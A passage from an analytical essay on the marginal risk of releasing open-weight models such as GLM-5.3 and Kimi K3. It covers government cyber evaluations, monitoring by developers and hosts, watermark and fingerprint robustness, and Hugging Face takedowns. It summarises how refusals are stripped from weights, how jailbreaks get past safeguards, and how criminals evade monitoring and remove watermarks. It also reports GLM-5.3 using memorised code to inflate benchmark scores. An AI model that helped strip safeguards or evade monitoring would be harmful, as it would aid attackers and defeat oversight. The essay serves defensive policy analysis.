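A developer could report both its model's increase over the best current open model and its increase over what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. The first figure would be more useful for the developer's own decision, because the second would attribute the effects of the first ten models to the developer of the eleventh, and withholding the eleventh wouldn't undo them. A government could use the second figure to see the total increase since the fixed date.

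The calculation also leaves out defences, which are the fifth step in Kapoor and colleagues' procedure. If better defences cut the risk by 5% between one release and the next, they nearly cancel the 5% increase from each release (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975), and the risk after ten releases is about 2.5% lower than at the start. So the accumulation argument shows only that risk could be rising despite a series of favourable assessments. Tse and colleagues add that even for a single model, a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm follows, because other people go on fine-tuning the model. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

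### The moving frontier

People who defend open releases often point out that open models trail closed ones. AISI measured this lag in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For open models from most of 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

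AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall in one if it can't sustain a long plan, however skilled it is at hacking. The figure for short tasks has some independent support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

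The open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At V4-Pro's price, an attacker can afford to try many companies to find one that is weakly defended.

An open model's marginal risk can be significant even if the model lags behind closed ones. When it reaches a closed model's level four months later, criminals may be able to use the same ability for the first time without refusals, monitoring or bans, though some will already have had part of it by jailbreaking closed models. The lag does give defenders time to prepare.

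The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published by British and American government testers in July 2026, was mostly reassuring. It put Moonshot's model significantly below the leading American ones. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and awards partial credit for each stage the model reaches on the way to a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

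In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may matter more to a criminal than the average. If the true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has a 65% chance of completing at least one attack.

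That figure is rough, because with only ten attempts the true rate could be under 1% or over 40%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 did worse than the American models, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, and criminals couldn't get them in that form.

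### GLM-5.3

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the hardest case for the view that open models add little to what criminals already have. The company launched it on August 14, 2026, and published the weights about two weeks later. Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported Z.AI's scores, which showed GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but behind it at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

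Two American assessments followed in September and seem to disagree. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic found it nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected organisations since April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) presents the figures side by side.

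| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only, every attempt counted | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |

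Vonk attributes the difference to scoring, since CAISI gives credit for partial progress and Anthropic counts only complete attacks. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models at the time, while Anthropic compared it with a model from April. If GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in August, it should have been about as good as an April model, which is roughly what Anthropic found. The six-attempt difference from Mythos Preview is small enough to be due to chance.

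Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. One of them had it look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour on the work themselves. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in a session that would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

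*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but didn't succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison is not entirely like for like. Vonk points out that Claude's customers can't attempt two of the three techniques, because one requires the weights and the other requires a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't offer. The remaining technique worked 64% of the time on GLM-5.3, while Claude refused. Still, it makes no difference to a criminal whether a technique fails or isn't available.

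Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from the model's weights, and it estimates that a team that has done this before would spend about $1,200. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

GLM-5.3 appears to add substantial risk compared with what criminals could already use. In government tests, open models' ExploitBench scores rose within one summer from 24% for GLM-5.2 to 32% for Kimi K3 and 61.1% for GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview had similar abilities earlier, but ordinary criminals couldn't sign up for it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, which could reduce the net harm.

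Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest here. It doesn't publish its own weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and its report ends by asking governments to test the successors. OpenAI has a commercial interest too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that its president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August about open models with hacking skills near the best available. But people without that interest have taken the findings seriously, including Vonk, who usually argues for models that people run themselves. In *a year to fix security*, the independent developer jyn mentions Anthropic's financial motive but says the company is right in this case. CAISI doesn't sell models, although it belongs to a government that is competing with China. Anthropic's interest is a better reason to doubt its wording than its measurements. It described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards",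 but it had measured safeguards that were easy to get past.

The best-known sceptic is Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has worked on open models. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he complained in *Interconnects* that the backlash against open models lumped too many unknowns together. According to a summary of his essay, *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, he thinks critics wrongly treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed and wrongly assume that anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's full real-world effect, even without the computing power and software needed to run it well.

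GLM-5.3 weakens the point about computing power. Its 320 billion weights won't fit on a laptop, but a criminal can rent the hardware, and Anthropic's sessions were cheap. The point about everything else a criminal needs is stronger. Anthropic's researcher spent less than an hour on the browser, but was an expert who knew what to ask for and could recognise a real flaw. An attacker then has to get victims to open the page, avoid detection and make money from whatever the files contain.

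In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says he thinks no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but a privately run agent could help with many tasks at once. If he is right, a benchmark like ExploitBench could understate what a model adds for criminals, because it measures only one of those tasks.

In October Lambert replied to the warnings about GLM-5.3 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against the warnings, and people who predict a wave of attacks should say when they expect it and accept that they were wrong if it doesn't come. But the weights had been public for about two months at most, and the public record rarely shows which model an attacker ran. The total number of break-ins would be a better test. A sharp rise in attacks on newly discovered flaws over the following year would count against Lambert.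 If there were no rise by late 2027, it would be fair to say that Anthropic had overstated the danger, unless defenders had used the time unusually well.

Later laboratory tests have mostly confirmed that GLM-5.3 is capable. It refused none of 13 realistic attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). It still trails the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In an evaluation published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

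Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this method doesn't work for a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models do this too, so it probably inflates absolute scores more than it distorts rankings. Recalling the original code also can't explain the discovery of unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's session.

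The remaining defence of the release is that somebody else would have done it anyway. Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on security instead. If that is right, a release doesn't add a permanent harm. It brings the harm forward:

harm added = extra harm per month × months until someone else releases an equally capable open model

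Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, about ten weeks after Z.AI published those of GLM-5.3. If Z.AI is responsible only for any extra harm GLM-5.3 made possible before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, it is responsible for about ten weeks' worth. Ten weeks can still matter a great deal to companies trying to fix their software before they are attacked.

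But this assumes that Moonshot would have released the same model if Z.AI had held back, which is doubtful. Moonshot aimed to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability, and what counts as an advance depends partly on what other companies have already released. If rival models had been weaker, Moonshot would have had to reduce its own model's hacking ability further to meet that aim.

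## Watching for misuse after release

The second strong reply to the pessimistic case is that other people may notice misuse even though the developer can't. Most people have to rent machines to run the largest open models, and the owners of those machines could see some of what a criminal does with them. Text, images and altered models may also carry traces of the model they came from. This reply is fairly good for large models on rented machines and poor for small models run at home. In fairness, it should be compared with the monitoring of closed models, which also misses a lot.

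### What monitoring of closed models catches

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company monitors the use of Claude. Detection software, staff or outside partners flag suspicious accounts. Investigators review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. The company then uses what it learned to improve detection.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking over roughly the previous year. The study covered only cases with enough detail to examine properly, so the total number banned was higher. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024.

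Ordinary criminals ran some of these networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and used an automated chatbot for other work. Other banned accounts posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

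Logs can help a company detect misuse even when its model refuses a request. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a large, well-resourced effort to suppress dissent. If the user had run an open model on a private computer, OpenAI would have seen neither the request nor the reports.

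Tracing a single account can also expose a whole operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, investigators traced about 70 fake news sites to one account and linked the account to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little attention.

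### What it misses

Nobody knows what share of misuse these companies catch, because they can count only the cases they find. They also choose which cases to publish. But Anthropic is fairly open about its failures, which show several ways to get around monitoring.

One way to evade monitoring is to use somebody else's account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid account. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. Checking customers' identities wouldn't have helped much, because the keys belonged to genuine customers.

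Criminals can also avoid detection by dividing the work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the developer spread the work over small, harmless-looking sessions. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of noticing a project that it sees all at once. If the criminal splits the project into ten parts, each with a 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm falls to 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The company can improve its chances by looking at an account's sessions together, unless the criminal also spreads them over several accounts.

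A ban may also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work, but the finished system kept working because it was already running on the customer's own machines with a local language model.

That case also shows how people can use closed and open models together. A Chinese military researcher ran a privately hosted model alongside Claude while building software for attacks on air defences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly notes that the people the company investigates may use different models at different stages. A company's logs may therefore cover only part of an operation, and a customer who loses access can move the rest of the work to an open model.

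Monitoring of open models could be as good as existing monitoring without catching everyone. It would have to catch some criminals, connect their activities and give somebody the power to interrupt them. Nobody can do any of this when a model runs on a private computer, but somebody might be able to when it runs on a rented machine.

### Who needs to rent a machine

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of more than 250 participants in three US government workshops. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". How much harder they are to monitor depends largely on their size.

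The minimum number of chips needed to hold a model is

number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory per chip

rounded up. AI companies use specialised chips called accelerators, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table assumes that each weight takes up 4 bits, or half a byte.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware needed just to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators |
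| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 accelerators, completely full |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 accelerator |
| A typical smaller model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 consumer graphics card |

These are minimums, because the machine also needs memory for the conversation. In practice, GLM-5.3 would need at least a third accelerator. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* gives the actual size of K3's files as 1.5 terabytes, which would require 19 accelerators.

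Few criminals own 19 accelerators, so most of those who want to use K3 will need to use someone else's. But the same newsletter mentions developers who have run K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards. That would take at least 47 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for an organised fraud group. A patient user can also keep most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

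Model size is also a poor measure of danger, since models that run on home computers are good enough for fraud and abuse imagery. Rented machines matter mainly for serious hacking and perhaps for biology, where the largest models' extra ability is useful. Even there, the advantage may not last. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has already turned a known browser flaw into a working attack. If small models keep improving, work that now needs a rented cluster will eventually run on a private machine.

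### What the owners of the machines could check

Inference providers and cloud companies are both in a position to notice misuse of a released model. An inference provider runs the model itself and receives every prompt. It can therefore do almost everything OpenAI or Anthropic does to catch misuse, including filtering requests, looking for patterns across a customer's sessions and banning accounts. A cloud company that rents out bare machines normally sees much less. It knows who pays, how many accelerators they use and roughly how much data goes in and out, but usually not what they ask the model.

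The most useful check a cloud company can make is of the customer's identity. It could ask for a company registration or identity document before renting out enough accelerators to run a model like K3. Police who traced an attack to a machine would then have a name. The check might also deter criminals who want to stay anonymous, although they could get around it with stolen accounts, just as stolen API keys get around checks at Anthropic. It wouldn't reveal a crime, since honest businesses rent far bigger clusters every day.

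Inference providers could also look for models stripped of their safeguards. A provider can compare a customer's uploaded file with a list of known stripped copies, but changing a single weight defeats an exact match. The provider could instead send the model a few dozen plainly harmful requests and see whether it refuses. This takes minutes and doesn't involve reading any customer's conversations. A model that answers all the requests isn't proof of a crime, since security researchers and novelists use such models too. But a provider could reasonably ask more questions of a customer who sells thousands of people access to one.

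Providers could do most of this now, but there is little evidence that they do. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that many organisations don't monitor for breaches of their terms of service, citing models fine-tuned to make child sexual abuse material as an example. This is weak evidence because it comes from anonymous remarks made in spring 2025, not a survey, and only about 24 of the 157 people at the largest workshop worked for companies that supply computing power or host models. Still, companies that host other developers' models don't seem to publish anything like OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, so outsiders can't tell whether they catch anyone.

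Companies have fairly weak reasons to monitor for misuse. Monitoring costs money, and customers rarely pay extra for it. Rao and colleagues found that the developer, the host and the company that builds an app each have only part of the information, and that promises of privacy to business customers may prevent them from sharing it. For example, a host might see suspicious prompts without knowing who sent them, while the app's owner might know the user but never look at the prompts.

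Developers of open models have some influence over the larger hosts. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could make abuse monitoring a condition. This would put many ordinary K3 users under some supervision, but it wouldn't affect small hosts or anyone willing to ignore the licence.

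### The cost to privacy

Many people choose open models so that nobody else reads what they type. A hospital may want that privacy even when it runs the model on rented machines. If every cloud company had to inspect prompts, open models would lose much of this advantage. Rao and colleagues list privacy as a barrier to monitoring in general, noting that even timestamps and activity details in an incident report could help someone identify a user.

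Monitoring intrudes mostly on innocent people because criminals are a small share of customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are criminals, and its software flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent customers. If investigators read the conversations in every flagged account, they will read the private conversations of about 111 innocent people for every criminal.

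Better software would help a lot. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent customer in 10,000, the provider would get about 100 false alarms alongside the 90 real ones. Anthropic's notes on the data say it found its 832 accounts using both automated safeguards and human investigators. A company that hosts open models would need something similar, and a small one may not be able to afford the investigators.

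A reasonable compromise would be for providers to check the identity of customers who rent large clusters, test whether publicly offered models refuse harmful requests, and read conversations only after a specific warning. Hospitals and companies running a model for their own staff would then lose little privacy, but providers would miss some criminals they could have caught by reading everything. That seems acceptable for fraud, which people commit easily without such models. The choice is harder for the models most capable in hacking and biology, where missing one customer could lead to much greater harm.

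### Hosts that don't check

When Anthropic bans a criminal, they lose access to Claude, at least until they find another account or a stolen key. Bans are much less effective for open models, because a criminal banned by one host can get exactly the same model from another. Suppose 20 companies host K3 and each independently turns away 90% of criminal customers. A criminal who tries all 20 still has an 88% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Hosts could share the names of people they ban, but that would create another privacy problem, and a mistaken ban by one host could then shut an innocent person out everywhere.

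That calculation assumes that every host tries to catch misuse. A company in a country with few rules, or with police who have other priorities, could host a copy of K3 with its refusals removed and sell access to anyone. Its customers wouldn't need 19 accelerators or the knowledge to remove the refusals themselves. Checks by every other host would do little to stop a criminal who knew about this one. Governments could press payment companies or network operators to cut the host off, but the host could accept cryptocurrency and move elsewhere.

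But such a host poses risks to criminals. It has their prompts and perhaps their payment details, which police would get if they seized its servers. It might also cheat them. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole its customers' login details and sold them. Criminals who buy access to a stripped model from strangers have nobody to complain to and take a similar risk.

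Checks by hosts would probably make the largest models less convenient to misuse and leave more evidence of misuse, at least while those models remain difficult to run at home. They wouldn't stop a determined group from using K3. Monitoring of closed models has the same limitation, but to a lesser degree, because one developer can impose the same rules on everyone who sells access to a model.

### Marks in text and images

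Watermarks in a model's output could in principle help detect misuse even when nobody can monitor the computer running the model. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a detector can find but a reader can't notice.

1. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to pick a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured tokens.
2. The program makes the favoured tokens more likely, and the model chooses as usual.
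3. A detector with the same key later counts how many tokens in a text were favoured.

An ordinary text of 200 tokens will contain about 50 favoured tokens by chance. If a detector finds 90, the odds of that happening by chance are roughly one in a billion, so the text almost certainly came from a watermarked model.

The developer of a closed model can watermark its text by running a program that favours certain tokens, but someone who runs an open model can leave that program out. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests watermarks that are part of the weights instead. One approach trains the model to imitate watermarked text until it favours those tokens without the program. Another, called GaussMark, adds small secret random numbers to some of the weights, and a detector checks whether a text fits those changes.

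The researchers marked a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, altered it in various ways and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. They set the detector to falsely flag 5% of unmarked texts. The table shows how many marked passages it caught.

| Alteration | Trained to imitate marked text | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compressed to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
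| Blended equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 75% | 69% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

Compressing a model hardly affects its watermark, which is good news because most people who run a model at home compress it. But anyone can remove the watermark by briefly fine-tuning the model on ordinary web text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* had already reported this weakness in 2023.

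Newer marks survive fine-tuning only somewhat better. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a mark on a Llama 3 model with the detector set to a stricter 1% rate of false alarms. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught 43% of marked texts, compared with at most 22% for earlier methods. After 1,500 steps, it caught 17%. The mark in *OpenStamp* (2026) held up better than three older ones, but fine-tuning weakened all of them. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that a small model kept its mark longer if it had trained on about 9 billion tokens of watermarked text instead of 40 million, though prolonged fine-tuning still weakened the mark. Training a large model on that much text would be expensive.

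Even a permanent mark would do little to stop fraud. It can show that a model wrote an email, but honest businesses use the same models, so a bank that blocked every marked message would also block many legitimate ones. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would also wrongly flag 10,000 of every million unmarked emails a company received. And criminals could switch to one of the many models that don't mark their output.

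The mark also doesn't identify the user. The operator of a closed service can match a suspicious text to an account in its logs, but the developer of an open model normally releases one file, so every copy carries the same mark. An investigator might be able to use the mark to link a batch of scam messages to the same model, which helps connect cases, but millions of people may have downloaded that model.

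Image marks have similar strengths and weaknesses. Some are labels attached to the file, which disappear if someone takes a screenshot. Others are tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can recognise. Tse and colleagues point out that someone running an open model can skip the program that adds such a mark, and can fine-tune or edit the weights to remove a mark built into them.

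Where a mark does survive, it is probably most useful in investigations of child sexual abuse material. Police can tell that an image is illegal without it, but they also need to know whether a real child is in danger. A reliable mark could help them decide which images to pursue first. They could infer very little from a missing mark, because the offender could have removed it. Even a marked image may show a real child, since offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real children.

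### Fingerprints that identify the parent model

A fingerprint can identify which published model an altered copy came from. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) divides fingerprinting methods into two groups. A developer can plant a fingerprint before release, or an investigator can look for characteristics that the model already has.

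To plant a fingerprint, the developer typically trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If a suspicious chatbot gives the same answer, it probably descends from that model. An investigator only needs to talk to the chatbot to check. But *KinGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one such fingerprint and made another unreliable. Blending the model with another model quickly erased both. KinGuard's own design survived every blend tested, although its inventors ran that test. An attacker can also target the fingerprint directly. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a technique, MEraser, that removes planted fingerprints and leaves the model useful.

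Investigators can instead compare the models' weights, internal calculations or typical answers. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a copy still resembles its parent much more than it resembles an unrelated model. Some of these methods can reconstruct a family tree of altered models. But many of them need the weights or internal calculations, which an investigator who can only chat with the model doesn't have.

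*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the parent of an altered model from the characteristic change in its internal calculations when it refuses a request. The method was highly accurate in a test with 76 altered models, and it still worked after fine-tuning, compression and blending. But it was vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, and investigators of serious misuse are most likely to find models that have been stripped of that training. Abliteration targets refusals directly, so it may well damage the pattern that the fingerprint relies on. Methods that compare other parts of the weights should be less affected.

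Fingerprints would help police identify a model found on a suspect's computer, since the file may have a made-up name and the suspect may not know what it is. Identifying the parent model quickly would make it easier to count the open models on seized computers. A host could run the same comparison on a customer's uploaded model and learn, before serving it, that it is an altered copy of K3.

Security companies could also use planted fingerprints to identify the model behind a criminal chatbot. Of two products sold as WormGPT, one turned out to run on Mixtral and the other on Grok, and the right response depended on the model. xAI could look for the accounts using Grok and ban them. Mistral could confirm that the other product used its model, but could not switch off the copy.

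## Model repositories and legal duties

Mistral can't switch off a criminal's copy of its model, but a website that hosts the copy can remove it, and a court can punish whoever made the copy. Takedowns make models stripped of their safeguards harder to find, though Hugging Face removes them unevenly. Existing laws as of December 2026 mostly bind identifiable companies and do little about an anonymous person who already has the file.

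### How model files spread

People who download a model from a repository such as Hugging Face can upload their own altered versions, each with its own page under the uploader's account. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025, and more than a million links between a model and one derived from it.

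People who have the file can also upload it to another website or share it peer to peer, using a program that downloads pieces of the file directly from other users' computers. Peer-to-peer sharing has no central copy to delete, and the file stays available as long as the users online have all the pieces between them. Sharing a 1.5-terabyte model this way is cumbersome, but a compressed model of 13.5 gigabytes is only about as big as a few high-definition films. The LoRA add-ons that adapt image generators are much smaller.

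### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces these clauses. The policy also forbids sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. Another clause requires people to take steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes this clause, which is apparently aimed at Australian users.

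Hugging Face can delete a file, suspend an account or "unrank" content, which presumably makes it harder to find without removing it. The company has tended to moderate lightly. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it called consent a core value but said it would intervene in conflicts between users only when necessary.

The policy does not explicitly ban removing a model's refusals, and many people upload models altered in this way. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. The count is rough because it misses altered models whose uploaders chose other tags, and it probably includes many near-duplicates, such as the same model compressed to different sizes.

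In early October, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of a leading open-weight model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the same uploader still had several stripped models on the site. One was another version of the same model without the advertisement in its name, and users could download it after accepting some conditions. Other uploaders openly said their models were built for attacks, and the creators of one claimed it had written working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

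Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes is similar, although its policy on them is much clearer. In July 2025, journalists sent the company links to models for making deepfake pornography of celebrities, some of whom had become famous as teenagers. It removed some of the models but didn't ban the users who had uploaded the most, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, Transformer found a user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Its *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* adds that most of the users from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their models were gone.

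Tools that weren't made for abuse can also be misused. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) records that the research group AI Forensics tested nine image editors on Hugging Face and got fake nudes from seven of them without having to bypass any security. The sample is small, but a user who wanted such an image evidently didn't need a specialised tool.

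### Where an unrestricted model becomes a criminal tool

Language models stripped of their refusals are a harder case than deepfake tools because people disagree about what the models are for. The developer of one program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, called the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thought offering stripped models to everybody was different. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how this kind of removal works, said he felt a bit torn.

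A repository could remove only models that people advertise for crime. This rule is easy to apply and hardly affects legitimate users, but an uploader can easily evade it by deleting a few words from the model's name and offering the same weights. Hugging Face's removal in October looks like an application of this rule, although the company hasn't explained its decision.

The repository could instead run the kind of refusal test that inference providers could use, and remove any model that fails. Uploaders couldn't avoid removal by changing the label. But GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks in its original form, so a strict version of this rule would also remove some models that nobody had stripped. To target only stripped copies, a host would have to check whether each one refuses much less than its parent.

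GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* explains that GitHub judges tools that make sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent in context, including how their makers configured and marketed them. This is probably the best of the available rules, but it requires human judgement, which is hard to apply to the more than two million models on Hugging Face. A sensible compromise would be to remove models advertised for crime, keep search results free of other models whose safeguards have been removed, and require an identity check for the most capable of these, since a box that anyone can tick before downloading achieves almost nothing. Security researchers would lose a little convenience and privacy.

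### What a takedown achieves

Removing a model from the largest repository makes it harder to find. Links in guides and forum posts stop working, and people who still want the model have to look on less familiar sites, where the file may be broken or contain malware.

A takedown doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded, so its effect depends on how many people have one. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reposting it elsewhere after a takedown. The chance that it reappears is about 5% if 50 people have it and above 99.99% if 10,000 do. The rate is invented, but the example shows why removing an obscure tool on its first day can work even though removing a famous one after a month can't.

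Many tools for making deepfakes are fairly obscure. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 such models online, with almost 15 million downloads in total, or about 430 each on average. At the invented rate, a tool with 430 downloads has a 35% chance of reappearing.

Organised users can save a whole collection of banned models at once. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users reposted more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face after another model-sharing site banned them under pressure from payment companies. The ban would have achieved more if the large repositories had shared a list of removed files, though such a list would catch only exact copies.

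### Restrictions in licences

A licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use a model. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or making malware. "Responsible AI" licences, one of which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, also require anyone who passes on the model or an altered version to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

Many open models have no terms restricting their use. In the sample examined by *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, and Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate policy. The same paper argues that the popular Apache 2.0 licence grants such broad rights that developers cannot add restrictions on use. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with acceptable-use policies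 were gaining a larger share of downloads.

Even where a restriction exists, it tends to vanish as people alter the model and pass it on. Xu and colleagues started with 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of alteration. At each step they checked whether the descendant's public licence still contained such restrictions. The share that did roughly halved every 1.31 steps, so after n steps it is about

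0.5^(n / 1.31)

| Steps from the original | Share still showing restrictions, by the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 20% |
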